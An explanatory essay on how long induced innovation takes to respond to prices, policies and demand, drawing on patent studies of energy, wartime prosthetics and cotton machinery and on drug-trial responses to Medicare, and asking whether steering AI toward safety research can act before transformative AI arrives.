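# Time lags of induced innovation and short timelines to transformative AI

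## The argument that steering comes too late

Induced innovation is invention prompted by a price, market or policy that makes one kind of technology more worth inventing. Economists have long used the idea to explain why expensive labour leads to labour-saving machines and expensive fuel to equipment that burns less of it. It also suggests that governments and funders might influence what inventors work on by changing what is profitable. But that influence takes time to work, and some forecasters expect AI to transform the economy within a few years, so it can look as though any attempt to redirect AI this way would come too late.

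### Induced innovation

The idea goes back to the British economist John Hicks's *The Theory of Wages* (1932), which tried to explain why obvious labour-saving inventions were common, while clear cases of important capital-saving ones were so rare that economists kept citing the same example, wireless. Hicks argued that a change in the relative prices of labour and capital is itself "a spur to invention", and that inventors then look for ways to use less of whatever has become more expensive. Capital in Europe had grown faster than labour for centuries, which had made labour relatively expensive. Hicks also considered whether people simply notice labour-saving machines more, because they cause more social friction, or whether the mechanical sciences happened to favour them, but he thought neither explanation went far enough.

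Hicks called inventions prompted by a change in relative prices "induced" and all others "autonomous". He noted that some induced inventions are profitable only at the new prices, while others would have been profitable at the old prices too, if anyone had known about them. A change in incentives can therefore lead people to find useful inventions that nobody had looked for before.

Suppose a gas water heater costs a household $300 a year to run. A better-insulated design that burns a tenth less gas saves $30 a year, and the manufacturer may decide that this isn't worth an engineer's time. If the price of gas doubles, the same design saves $60 a year, or $600 over ten years, and customers will pay noticeably more for it. The manufacturer then assigns engineers to insulation who would otherwise have worked on something else, such as a quieter burner. The company may employ no more engineers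 than before, in which case the price has changed the direction of its research but not the amount. *The induced innovation hypothesis and energy-saving technological change* (Newell, Jaffe and Stavins, 1999) distinguishes the overall rate of innovation from its direction for this reason, and extends Hicks's hypothesis from prices to government regulations.

Most new technologies have some way to go after the engineers are done. Popp (2003), in *Lessons From Patents*, follows the economist Joseph Schumpeter in dividing technological change into three stages:

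- **Invention:** someone has the idea.
- **Innovation:** a firm turns the idea into a product it can sell.
- **Diffusion:** people take the product up.

Economists usually study invention and innovation together, which is why "induced innovation" covers both. Prices and regulations affect every stage. Expensive gas gives the manufacturer a reason to design a better heater and households a reason to buy it, but most households will keep their old heater until it fails.

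Diffusion tends to follow an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, speeding up, and levelling off as the market fills up. Popp describes two explanations for the slow start. In the epidemic model, people adopt a technology when they hear about it from others who have it, so adoption is slow until word spreads. In the probit model, potential buyers differ in how much they would gain, and each one buys once the technology is cheap enough or good enough to be worth buying. A subsidy or a tax can make people buy sooner by raising the gain, but it can't make everyone buy at once.

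Talking about "the" lag of induced innovation is therefore risky. A response lag is the time between a change in incentives or funding and a specified part of its effect, so its length depends greatly on which part is specified. The same rise in the gas price might produce new patents quickly but take a very long time to change the heaters in most homes.

### What it would mean to steer AI

Steering technology means deliberately changing which technologies people develop, or in which order, rather than speeding up or slowing down all of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea as differential technological development. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* defines it as changing the relative timing of technologies to make use of the ways one reduces the risk of another.

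The stress on timing comes from a pessimistic premise that Bostrom called the technology completion conjecture: as long as research continues, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology could give them. If that is even roughly right, nobody can keep a dangerous technology away for good, but people may still be able to develop the remedy first. Sandberg gives the example of vaccines, which could have prevented the great epidemics in the New World if they had come before long-range sea voyages, and there is no strong reason why they couldn't have. Cryptographers are now working on ciphers that can withstand quantum computers, and they hope to have them in place before anyone builds a quantum computer powerful enough to break the old ones.

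For AI, steering means doing more work on safety and defensive uses, or doing it earlier, relative to work on raw capability. Safety work is mostly alignment, the attempt to build systems whose goals are compatible with human interests. Sandberg thinks disaster is likely if powerful AI arrives before a method of ensuring its safety. Defensive work develops technologies that protect people from harm by AI or by people using it. In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gives open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air and better computer security as examples. He also wants developers to build AI as a tool for people rather than as a highly autonomous agent, which would replace a riskier kind of AI with a less risky one.

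Some of the proposed ways to steer AI work much as the gas price does on water heaters. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) summarises a programme by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who wants to direct AI away from merely replacing workers. Under this programme, the government would even out the taxes on labour and capital, so that firms get no artificial advantage from automation, and would direct research subsidies and tax credits towards AI that complements human work. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) is meant for a wider group, which includes philanthropic research funders and companies as well as governments. In each case, somebody changes the incentives or the funding and then has to wait for researchers to respond.

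An AI laboratory can act more directly. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that initially gives 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to paying customers. Extra computing power for safety has to come from one of the other two uses. Taking it from customers is steering in the strict sense, because every new capability still arrives on its original date, with more safety research behind it. If it comes from capability research, the whole frontier slows down too. As a precedent for such commitments, Gan cites OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote, over four years, 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to work on aligning superintelligent AI. A shift like this is a reallocation, which moves existing staff, money or computing power to another use without waiting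 for new researchers or firms.

### The argument in four premises

Buterin had argued for defensive technology in an earlier essay, and he found the reply from people who work on AI safety the most compelling. They agreed that if strong AI were half a century away, there would be time to build these good technologies. But they thought artificial general intelligence was likely three years away, and superintelligence another three years after that. On that schedule, accelerating the good technologies would not be enough, and somebody would also have to slow the dangerous ones. In response, Buterin discussed legal liability for harms from AI. If that proved too weak, he would favour a standing ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment. Such a cut would give steering time to work, but would not itself change the direction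 of research.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), at the policy research organisation RAND, acknowledge the same difficulty with their own recommendations. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, they concede that under the shortest credible timelines, many of the research investments and institutional preparations they discuss would not mature in time to be useful.

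Transformative AI here means AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

1. Steering by prices and policy takes years to decades to change the technology in use.
2. Transformative AI will arrive within a few years.
3. AI research responds no faster than energy or medicine did.
4. Only effects that arrive before transformative AI matter.

Therefore steering now makes little difference.

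A little notation helps to show how the pieces fit. Let $E$ be the whole effect that a steering measure would eventually have, let $F(t)$ be the share of that effect that has arrived $t$ years after the measure begins, and let $T$ be the time left until transformative AI. If later effects count for nothing, the part of the effect that matters is

$$E \cdot F(T).$$

Judging by the historical lags, $F$ rises slowly in energy and medicine, and the argument extends this to AI by comparing the fields. If little time is left, $F(T)$ is small, but not zero. The median lag is the time by which half of the eventual effect has arrived, so a measure with a median lag longer than $T$ will still have had some effect by then. How much depends on the shape of $F$, so the "little" in the conclusion is a matter of degree.

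The conclusion needs all four premises. For example, if a tax or subsidy could change the technology in use within months, even a few years would be plenty of time to steer, however sure one was about the arrival of transformative AI. The first premise would fail given evidence that prices or policies have changed what people use, and not only what they patent, within a few years.

Buterin's critics relied on the second premise, since they agreed that fifty years would be enough. A strong case that transformative AI will not arrive before the lags have passed would defeat that premise. Uncertainty about the date also weakens it, though less. Someone who thinks a long wait is as likely as not should still give steering at least half the value it would have if the wait were certain to be long.

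The argument uses energy and medicine because economists have measured lags there, but those measurements don't obviously apply to AI. A drug must be tested on patients and a power station must be built, whereas a new training method for an AI model needs neither step and could reach the strongest models once a few companies adopted it. Without the third premise, then, the slow record of other industries is little evidence about AI. Evidence that AI research changes direction much faster than those industries did, whether or not AI systems do the research, would defeat that premise.

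The last premise is easy to miss, and it needs a reason behind it, because maturing late does not by itself make work worthless. The critics Buterin quotes feared that the world would be destroyed or fall into an irreversible trap. If transformative AI brings either outcome, a safety method that matures a year later is worthless. A good argument that late results can still change how the transition turns out, or how people fare after it, would defeat the premise.

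Short timelines also help the case for steering in one way. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann argued that any separation of useful from harmful technology would probably dissolve within a decade, and he took this as a reason not to rely on it. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, replies that if transformative AI could come soon, several years of separation might be quite valuable. A lead that fades after ten years is still useful if the next five years matter most. This argument supports only measures that take effect quickly, so it doesn't answer the objection that other measures are too slow.

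### The choice between slow and fast measures

The argument matters most to people choosing between measures that work at different speeds. A foundation can fund doctoral training in AI safety, which produces researchers some years from now, or it can pay working researchers to change topic. Clancy describes a related problem for a philanthropist who wants to make science in general more productive. Faster science might bring forward the ability to engineer new bioweapons, so that it arrives before the defences AI might have supplied. Whether the philanthropist's grants do good or harm therefore depends on which comes first.

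The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, while the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month. Technical change can also make a rule less effective. Some current rules apply only to models whose training used more than a set amount of computing power, but developers have since learned to improve models by using more computing power when the model is answering. Because of this mismatch, Sarma and colleagues advise governments, funders and laboratories to begin immediately and give priority to actions they can carry out quickly. They don't advise dropping slower investments such as research programmes and talent pipelines, because these take years to mature on any timeline and will be worth having if transformative AI comes later than the boldest forecasts suggest. They also set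 out the case against planning too heavily for short timelines, which is that money spent on speculative scenarios is not available for present problems.

Laboratories can act the fastest of the three because they already have the computing power they would redirect. But delay still makes their safety research less useful. In Gan's model, safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that lowers every later risk, so knowledge gained early protects against more risks than the same knowledge gained near the end.

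## How fast patenting responds to prices

Patent records are the best evidence economists have about how quickly inventors react to prices. Each patent has a date and a detailed classification, so researchers can count the patents for solar power or artificial legs in any year and compare the counts with prices or demand at the time. Patenting usually starts to respond within about a year, but the full response can take more than a decade. People can therefore cite the same study as evidence that innovation is fast or slow, depending on whether they measure the lag to the start of the response or to its end.

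### Four meanings of "the lag"

Suppose a country's inventors patent 100 improvements to insulation a year, and a lasting rise in the price of gas will eventually bring this up to 140. The count reaches 105 in the first year, 120 in the fourth and 139 by the fifteenth.

Inventors first reacted after one year. The median lag is four years, because by then half of the 40 extra patents a year have appeared. The full effect takes fifteen years or more, depending on how close to 140 one wants to get. The mean lag is the average time the annual count took to reach each of the 40 steps from 100 to 140. It is usually longer than the median because the last few steps take so long to reach.

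All four numbers describe the same response, and the longest is fifteen times the shortest.

### The geometric lag

To estimate a separate effect for every year after a price change, an economist would need far more data than most industries provide. A common shortcut is to assume that the effect arrives in shrinking instalments, each a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of the one before. Economists call this a geometric distributed lag. If the year of the price change is year 0, the share of the eventual effect that arrives in year $k$ is

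$$(1-\lambda)\lambda^k.$$

With $\lambda = 0.8$, for example, 20 percent arrives in the first year, 16 percent in the second and just under 13 percent in the third. After $n$ years the share still to come is $\lambda^n$, so the share that has arrived is

$$F(n) = 1-\lambda^n.$$

This is the same $F$ as in the argument that steering comes too late, now with a specific formula. Half of the effect has arrived when $\lambda^n = 1/2$, so the median lag is $\ln 0.5/\ln\lambda$. The mean lag, which weights each year's number by that year's share of the effect, is $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$. The effect never quite reaches its full size, so a time to the full effect has to be measured to a threshold such as 90 percent.

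Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, used US patents from 1970 to 1994 to estimate how inventors respond to the price of energy. The estimates cover 11 technologies, some that supply energy, such as solar power, and some that save it, such as the recovery of waste heat. Popp measured each technology's share of all successful patent applications by Americans in a given year, so that a change in patent law that affected every field equally would cancel out. The long-run elasticity came to 0.354, and $\lambda$ to 0.829. The lags follow from $\lambda$ alone:

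$$\text{median} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.829} \approx 3.7 \text{ years}, \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{0.829}{1-0.829} \approx 4.85 \text{ years}.$$

Popp's 2003 review swaps the two labels, giving a mean of 3.71 years and a median of 4.86, so its figure for how long half of the response took is about a year too long. The formula for the mean also counts everything that arrives in the first year as having no lag. If each year's effect arrives evenly over the year, the mean lag is about half a year longer.

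| Years since the price change | Share of the eventual effect on patenting that has arrived |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 3 | 43% |
| 5 | 61% |
| 10 | 85% |

Ninety percent takes a little over twelve years.

The elasticity determines the size of the eventual effect. If energy prices double and stay there, a typical energy technology's share of patents eventually rises by about 28 percent. It is up 4 percent after one year and 16 percent after five.

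In Popp's model, inventors respond to the future price they expect, which they estimate from a weighted average of past prices that gives older prices less weight. A company that has seen one expensive year may well wait to see whether the price stays high before it changes its research. If such waiting is the main reason patenting lags behind prices, inventors should react faster to a change they expect to last, such as a tax that all the main parties support. But slow research would produce much the same pattern in the data, and Popp's estimate doesn't separate the time research takes from the time inventors take to change their expectations.

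The shape of the response is also an assumption. A geometric lag always assigns the largest share of the effect to the first year, regardless of how inventors actually responded, so the 17 percent in the table is less reliable than the finding that about half of the effect arrives within four or five years.

### The solar boom

The first lesson in Popp's 2003 review is that innovation responds quickly to incentives. Popp was writing about climate policy, where five years is a short wait for more than half of an effect because the problem lasts for generations.

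Patenting seems to respond much faster in the raw counts than in the estimates. US inventors applied for 10 solar energy patents in 1972, the year before the first oil crisis, then 36 in 1973, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975. That is a twentyfold rise in three years, while the elasticity implies growth of only a few percent a year, even if prices double.

Solar energy was an extreme case. Popp's 1999 draft of *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* gives yearly patent counts for 22 technologies, and the larger and older fields changed much less. Patents on general heat-exchange equipment rose by about half, from 340 in 1972 to 505 in 1977. Fuel cell patents fell at first, from 33 in 1972 to 26 in 1974. An estimate that averages over fields like these will be far below the solar figures.

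Popp also suspected that some of the early solar patents needed little new research. Inventors may have had workable ideas before the crisis that weren't worth selling while energy was cheap, then taken them "off the shelf" when prices rose. The draft's regressions, which used only the current and previous year's prices, fit this explanation. For technologies that supply energy, many of which were new to the market, the elasticity was 1.08 for the current year's price and −0.89 for the previous year's. A lasting 1 percent price rise would therefore raise patenting by about 1.1 percent in the first year but leave it only about 0.2 percent higher in the second. For technologies that save energy, which were mostly well established, the elasticities were 0.80 and 0.27, so the effect grew in the second year, as improving a mature product usually means starting a new research project.

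If Popp is right about the shelf of unused ideas, the size of the first jump in patenting depends partly on how many of these ideas a field has, and fewer would be left if a second price shock came soon afterwards.

The boom was also short. Solar patenting peaked at 367 applications in 1977 and had fallen to 208 by 1981, when energy prices peaked. The decline began under President Carter, when political support for energy research was at its highest, so Popp doubted that waning government interest was the cause. Popp's preferred explanation is that the field was running out of good ideas. Inventors cite the earlier patents they build on, and in most of these technologies newer patents were less likely to be cited than older ones, even after adjusting for the number of later patents that could have cited them. In an average year, changes in the usefulness of existing knowledge moved patenting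 by 6.8 percent, compared with 3.4 percent for changes in energy prices.

The 2002 estimates control for the stock of knowledge, so the shares in the table show how prices affect patenting in a field that isn't running out of ideas. In practice, researchers use up the best opportunities and move elsewhere, so patenting may peak long before the twelve years are over. For someone who wants to steer research, the early years of a response are therefore more valuable than the table suggests, and the later years are less valuable.

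### Patents and usable products

Patenting also looks fast because inventors apply early. Applying was cheap, and an early priority date helped against rivals with a similar idea, so inventors had good reason to apply as soon as they had something to describe. *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition* (Dugoua and Gerarden, 2023) cites a survey in which the research behind a patent application took less than two years on average, and three years or less for 80 to 90 percent of patents.

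Economists prefer to sort patents by application date for this reason. The yearly count then follows research activity closely, and Popp treats it as a measure of research effort as well as of results. The patent office took another two years on average to grant the energy patents in Popp's data, and a grant doesn't mean that a product is on sale. Most patents turn out to have little commercial value, which suggests that few people ever use the inventions in them. The median lag of 3.7 years in patents is therefore the time companies took to make half of the eventual change in their research. The inventions took longer to reach customers, and many never did.

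Measuring the products directly would be better, but fewer studies do. *The induced innovation hypothesis and energy-saving technological change* looks at the appliance models that manufacturers offered for sale. Over about two decades, rising energy prices accounted for a quarter to a half of the improvement in the models' average energy efficiency. The response was stronger after the government required labels showing how much energy each model used, presumably because buyers could then see what they would save.

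In another case from Popp's review, new equipment followed a new law by about five years. Before 1990, most new coal-fired power stations in the United States had to fit scrubbers that removed 90 percent of the sulphur dioxide from their smoke. Power companies gained nothing by removing more, so inventors worked on making scrubbers cheaper to run. The Clean Air Act of 1990 introduced tradable pollution permits, which made every extra tonne removed worth money. In 1995, the first year of trading, power companies installed 11 new scrubbers that removed at least 95 percent. Overall scrubber patenting was lower after the Act than before it, so patent counts alone would not show the shift towards removing more sulphur dioxide.

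Public research funding can take longer than price changes to have an effect. Popp found lags of up to ten years between government energy funding and the resulting publications.

### Established inventors and newcomers

Popp's estimates come from a single country. *The Impact of Energy Prices on Green Innovation* (Ley, Stucki and Woerter, 2016) covers ten manufacturing industries between 1980 and 2009 in 18 OECD countries, which produced more than 95 percent of the world's patented inventions. When an industry's average energy price over the previous five years was 10 percent higher, it produced 3.4 percent more green inventions, and its ratio of green inventions to others was 4.8 percent higher. Ley and colleagues interpret the difference between these two percentages as a sign that some green research displaced other research.

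When they tried different lags, the elasticity was 0.14 with the price from one year earlier and 0.24 with the price from five years earlier. These figures shouldn't be added together, because energy prices change slowly and a country with expensive energy five years ago probably still had it last year. But the pattern suggests that the response keeps growing for at least five years. That fits the long tail in Popp's estimates, though it is harder to reconcile with the assumption that the largest part of the response comes first. One reason for the delay may be that Ley and colleagues counted only inventions with an international patent application, which costs more, so a company probably waits until it has something promising before applying.

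The size of the effect remains uncertain. Their estimate of the elasticity fell to about 0.15 with other statistical methods and rose to as much as 0.68 with a fuller list of fuels. Using Popp's weights for past prices, they got 0.39, which is close to their main result. But this doesn't independently test Popp's lag, because they took the weights from him.

Dugoua and Gerarden followed individual inventors, and their results help explain why part of the response is slow. They looked at patents on "clean" electricity (renewable and nuclear power) and the price of natural gas, its main competitor. Gas is difficult to transport between continents, so prices differ widely by region. In 2009 they fell steeply in North America because of shale gas, but they stayed high elsewhere. The study estimated how a 1 percent rise in the gas price changes the number of clean patents from each inventor already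 in the field and the number of inventors who enter it.

| Group | Effect of last year's price | Effect of the last three years' prices together |
|---|---|---|
| Inventors with earlier clean patents | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Entrants who had never patented | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| Entrants from fossil-fuel and related technologies | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Entrants from outside energy | 0.04 | −0.06 |

Established inventors seem to have made most of their three-year response within a year, while newcomers made less than half of theirs. This comparison is rough, because the estimated effect of last year's price also includes some of the effect of similar prices in earlier years. Inventors from outside energy showed no clear response.

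Dugoua and Gerarden then calculated the effect over ten years of a 54 percent rise in gas prices, which is the rise a carbon price of $51 a tonne would have caused in 2014. Clean patenting would increase by 26 percent, and 71 percent of the extra patents would come from people who already had clean patents, who normally produce only about half of the total. Inventors who moved from fossil-fuel and related work would supply 6.5 percent of the increase. Most energy inventors specialise, and only about 10 percent of them patent in both clean and other energy technologies over a three-year period.

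On this evidence, a price rise works quickly mainly by getting more out of people already in the right field, while moving people between fields takes longer and achieves less. The solar boom must have been different, because the handful of inventors patenting solar devices in 1972 could hardly have produced most of the 218 applications in 1975. Most of the work must have come from newcomers, perhaps because the oil crisis was a much bigger shock than ordinary movements in the price of gas.

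### Inventors in wartime

Patenting has also responded quickly to other emergencies. Bloom and co-authors, whose work Clancy describes in *When Extreme Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, searched the text of US patent applications for terms such as "telework" and "video chat". The share of applications about remote work jumped when the COVID-19 pandemic began.

Wars are a cleaner test than most price changes because the demand comes from outside the industry. Clemens and Rogers (2023), in *Demand Shocks, Procurement Policies, and the Nature of Medical Innovation*, studied artificial limbs. About 35,000 Union soldiers survived the US Civil War with amputations, and the First World War left some 300,000 veterans worldwide with amputations. In both wars, US patenting of artificial limbs rose to nearly 2.7 times the level expected if it had followed other medical and mechanical patents, and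 it stayed high for several years. British inventors patented more artificial limbs during the First World War but not during the American Civil War, and Spain, which fought in neither, had no increase in either period. A general advance in the technology is therefore unlikely to explain the increases.

For the Civil War, Clemens and Rogers estimate that a 1 percent increase in potential revenue led to about 1 percent more patents. Economists usually find a smaller response for medical innovation, even in the long run. Clemens and Rogers suggest that inventors may react faster to a crisis than to ordinary market growth. The true response was somewhat faster than their data show, because US patents before 1873 gave only the date of issue, which came some time after the inventor applied.

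The content of the patents changed as well as their number. The Union government paid a modest fixed price for artificial limbs, $75 for a leg and $50 for an arm, and the share of limb patents that stressed cheaper or easier production doubled during the war. This shift was much smaller in the First World War, when military doctors had more say over which limb a veteran got and wanted attachments that would help him return to work.

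The Civil War also caused a crisis in Britain's cotton mills, because a naval blockade restricted supplies from the American South, which had provided 77 percent of their raw cotton in 1860. The only other large supplier was India, whose cotton was of lower quality and much harder to clean. In *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, Hanlon (2014) counted British patents for the three kinds of machine that mattered most for Indian cotton: gins, which separate the fibres from the seeds, and the machines that open and clean the fibres before spinning. These patents rose relative to those for other cotton-spinning machinery in the first year of the war. The early patents were mostly for simple improvements, and later ones were for more advanced machines. Patenting peaked three years into the war and stayed high for a year or two after it ended.

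Hanlon's evidence goes beyond patents. Dobson & Barlow, one of the largest makers of textile machinery, produced four different gin designs in four years, and often introduced a new one soon after someone had filed a patent on gins. Hanlon also calculates that the mills' waste from Indian cotton fell by 19 to 30 percent from 1862 to 1868.

Cotton prices also changed in a way that suggests mills were using the new machines. When the blockade began, Indian cotton became plentiful compared with American cotton, and its relative price fell. From late 1862, the relative price recovered to its pre-war level and stayed there or higher until 1874, although Indian cotton was still far more plentiful than before the war. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton had also become more plentiful relative to American cotton, but their relative prices stayed low. Brazil and Egypt were small suppliers, and inventors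 hadn't designed machines for their cotton. The most likely explanation is that better machinery had made Indian cotton worth more to the mills.

This is evidence against the claim that prices always take many years to change the technology in use, although conditions in the cotton industry were unusually favourable. Britain already had a large and inventive machinery industry, and historians have found many earlier cases in which it responded to the market within a year or two. Mill owners were also desperate, because output fell by as much as half and hundreds of thousands of workers lost their jobs or went on short time. Owners who might otherwise have kept their old machines for years had good reason to replace them, even though this took a great deal of capital.

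## How fast drug pipelines respond to markets and funding

New medicines take longer to reach customers than new cotton gins did, because companies have to test medicines on people before selling them. Regulators and commercial databases record each stage of testing, so economists can see at which stage a response to a bigger market or research budget begins. Companies start extra trials within a year or two of such a change. Extra drug discoveries take most of a decade to appear, and public money for basic research can take two decades to lead to a new drug.

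### The stages of a new medicine

The lengths below are typical for the United States but vary a lot between drugs, and most candidates fail at some stage.

| Stage | What happens | Usual length |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | Scientists work out how a disease develops and find a target in the body for a drug to act on | Often decades |
| Discovery and preclinical work | A company finds a compound that acts on the target and tries it on cells and animals | 3 to 6 years |
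| Phase I trials | Doctors check in a small group that the drug is safe | 1 to 2 years |
| Phase II trials | A few hundred patients take the drug to see whether it works | 2 to 3 years |
| Phase III trials | Several thousand patients take it | 2 to 4 years |
| Approval | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the results | About 1 year |

Published estimates of drug development time differ partly because they start from different stages. Kao and Oostrom (2024), in *Representation in Product Development*, put it at 8 to 12 years. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, give 10 to 15 years from research to approval. Popp (2015), in *Using Scientific Publications to Evaluate Government R&D Spending*, gives an average of nine years just from the first human tests to the application for approval.

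Each phase of drug development costs more than the one before, and companies usually have more candidates than they are willing to pay to test. If the market for one of these grows, the company can start a trial fairly soon because it has already done the discovery work. If a disease has no promising candidates, companies responding to a bigger market must first look for one.

### Extra trials after Medicare Part D

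Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some disabled people. Until 2006 it paid for drugs that patients received in hospitals and doctors' offices, but for very few that they took at home. In December 2003 Congress passed a law to cover drugs taken at home under a programme called Part D, which began in January 2006. The law made drugs for the diseases of old age more profitable but had little effect on the profitability of other drugs, so economists could compare the two groups.

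Blume-Kohout and Sood (2008), in *The Impact of Medicare Part D on Pharmaceutical R&D*, counted the drugs that entered each phase of trials between 1998 and 2007 in 27 classes, such as antidepressants and osteoporosis drugs. They then checked whether trials grew faster after 2003 in the classes where Medicare patients filled more of the prescriptions. In the average class, that share was 42 percent. For such a class they estimate these increases over the earlier trend:

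| Drugs entering | 2004–05 | 2006–07 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 37% | 52% |
| Phase II | 44% | 60% |
| Phase III | about 100% | nearly 200% |

The Phase III figures are the least reliable. In a typical class, only three drugs a year entered Phase III, so a few extra trials produce a large percentage increase. Blume-Kohout and Sood also converted their estimates to percentages with an approximation that is accurate only for small changes. An exact conversion would make the last figure a sixfold rise, which is hard to believe. It's safer to conclude only that trials in all three phases had begun to rise by 2004–05.

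That was before Part D paid for any prescriptions, so this is an anticipation effect, a response to a change that people expect but that hasn't taken effect yet. A company starting a trial in 2004 had no reason to wait for coverage to begin in 2006, because it wouldn't sell the drug for several years. There are even signs of anticipation in 2003, while Congress was still debating the law. Companies started fewer Phase III trials that year, but most of the cuts were in drug classes that Medicare patients used little. Neither Phase I trials nor companies' research spending showed this pattern in 2003.

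Part D seems to have changed the direction of drug research more than the amount. The total number of drugs entering trials after 2003 was not significantly above its earlier trend, and Phase III trials fell below trend in classes where Medicare's share was 20 percent or less. But there is some evidence that the amount rose too. *Pharmaceutical Innovation and Drug Policy* compares pharmaceutical innovation with innovation in other industries. It finds no relative change in 2002–2005 but a relative rise in 2004–2007, which it attributes to the new drug coverage.

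Many of the extra trials tested old drugs. In 2007, six cholesterol treatments entered Phase III, up from two or three in earlier years. Five of the six used only ingredients already on the market, alone or in new combinations. Companies could skip the first two phases for these drugs, which helps explain why trials in Phase III, the most expensive phase, increased so quickly. In 2004, the economist Amy Finkelstein suggested a similar explanation for vaccines. Companies started more trials of certain vaccines after three policy changes made those vaccines more profitable, and Finkelstein inferred that the companies had feasible products "on the shelf". Popp suggested the same explanation for the early solar patents.

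Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins (2021), in *Market Size and Research*, offer further evidence that companies responded with drugs they already had. They followed only new molecular entities, drugs whose active ingredient nobody has sold before. In 2004 and 2005, approvals of these drugs rose by about 2.5 percent for every extra percentage point of Medicare's share of a disease's patients. That was too soon for any company to have discovered and tested a new drug, so companies must have pushed forward drugs already near the end of the pipeline. But Byrski and colleagues found no clear increase in Phase I to III trials of new molecular entities at any point up to 2016. They used a different database and different disease categories from Blume-Kohout and Sood, which may account for some of the disagreement between the two studies. The rest probably arises because Byrski and colleagues excluded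 drugs with old ingredients.

### A subsidy that worked at once

An earlier Medicare policy affected clinical trials quickly, without any anticipation. In June 2000 President Clinton ordered Medicare to start paying the routine medical costs of patients in clinical trials, such as hospital stays and laboratory tests. Until then, patients or drug companies often had to pay these costs, and doctors couldn't promise older volunteers that Medicare would cover them.

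Kao and Oostrom compared 424 diseases from 1995 to 2010. After the order, companies and other sponsors started 18 percent more trials on diseases with an above-average share of Medicare patients, relative to the other diseases. The increase began immediately, well before Congress passed Part D in 2003, and lasted at least seven years. The result holds when Kao and Oostrom leave out every year after 2003. Companies were responding to an existing subsidy that made the next trial cheaper, rather than anticipating Part D.

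The number of trials that accepted people over 65 also rose by 27 percent, and the average trial enrolled nearly 60 percent more of them. The effect stopped growing after 2005, partly because three medical centres had settled federal lawsuits over how they billed Medicare for trials, which made others more cautious about using the subsidy.

Trials on the diseases of old age were already increasing when Congress passed Part D, which makes the law's effect harder to isolate. But the evidence strengthens the case that late-stage research can change direction quickly, because a policy that cut the cost of trials and another that raised the reward for success both visibly affected trials within about two years.

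### Markets that companies can see coming

Acemoglu and Linn studied a change that companies could predict much further ahead, because it was foreseeable from population data decades in advance. As the large generation born after the Second World War aged, the market for drugs for young people shrank and the market for drugs for middle-aged people grew.

They divided drugs into 33 categories and counted FDA approvals in each five-year period from 1970 to 2000. For each category they calculated a potential market, which changes only with the number and incomes of people at each age, so that a successful new drug can't enlarge its own market. In simplified form, their model is

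$$E[N_{c,t}] = \exp(\alpha \ln M_{c,t+k} + \zeta_c + \mu_t).$$

Here $N_{c,t}$ is the number of approvals in category $c$ in period $t$, and $M$ is the potential market. The term $\zeta_c$ removes lasting differences between categories, and $\mu_t$ removes changes common to all of them. The elasticity $\alpha$ is the percentage change in approvals associated with a 1 percent larger market. Setting $k$ to 0 relates approvals to the market in the same period, and setting it to 1 relates them to the market five years later. The table gives the estimates of $\alpha$, with standard errors in brackets.

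| Type of drug | Market at the time | Market five years later |
|---|---|---|
| All new drugs except generic copies | 3.8 (1.2) | 1.7 (2.0) |
| New molecular entities only | 3.5 (1.2) | 5.8 (2.4) |

The elasticities look very large because they are measured against the potential market. A 1 percent increase in the potential market went with about a 4 percent increase in actual use, so approvals grew roughly in proportion to actual use.

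New drugs in general follow the current market size, while new molecular entities seem to follow the market size five years ahead. Acemoglu and Linn call the evidence for this anticipation inconclusive. For new molecular entities, the estimated effects of the current and future markets are too imprecise to tell apart, and neither was significant when both were in the same regression. The market five years earlier showed no sign of an effect, though it should have had one if the industry were slow and reacted only to past sales.

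Research on a drug begins 10 to 15 years before approval. If approvals rise at the same time as the market, or five years earlier, companies must have begun the research 10 to 20 years before the market grew. Because companies anticipated that growth, comparing only approvals and market size would show no lag, or a negative one, even though each drug still took more than a decade to develop.

Acemoglu and Linn use a model of competing companies to explain what limits how early companies develop drugs for a market they expect to grow. A company wants to own the best drug when the market becomes large. If it finishes too early, a rival may overtake it before the big sales begin. In the simplest version of the model, companies don't prepare in advance at all. They do so only if research has diminishing returns. Doubling this year's spending then yields less than twice as many drugs, so spreading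 the work over several years produces more drugs for the same money.

A government can get companies to act before a policy takes effect by announcing it early and making it credible. Part D coverage began about two years after the law passed, which gave companies enough time to start trials but not to discover drugs. To have new drugs ready by the time a policy takes effect, a government would have to announce it ten years or more in advance, and companies would have to believe that later governments would keep it.

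### Discoveries and basic research

In the data Byrski and colleagues used, Part D had no clear effect on the number of new molecular entities entering preclinical work until after 2011, eight years after the law. By 2015–16, a disease with a Medicare share 23 percentage points higher than another's had about 20 percent more of these new entities than earlier patterns would predict. For Alzheimer's disease, where 97 percent of patients were in Medicare, new drug candidates rose from about 20 a year to about 60.

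Evidence from cancer drugs covers approvals, at the end of the pipeline. Before Part D, Medicare paid for most infused chemotherapy but not for most cancer pills taken at home. Part D added coverage for these pills, and its rules required insurers to cover nearly all cancer drugs. In *Returns to Pharmaceutical Innovation in the Market for Oral Chemotherapy*, Bennette, Basu and colleagues (2017) compared approvals in 1994–2003 with those in 2008–2016, because they expected testing and approval to take 4 to 12 years. Approvals of pills rose by a further 5.7 percent for each additional percentage point in the share of a cancer's patients who were 65 or older. The study found no significant pattern of this kind for infused drugs.

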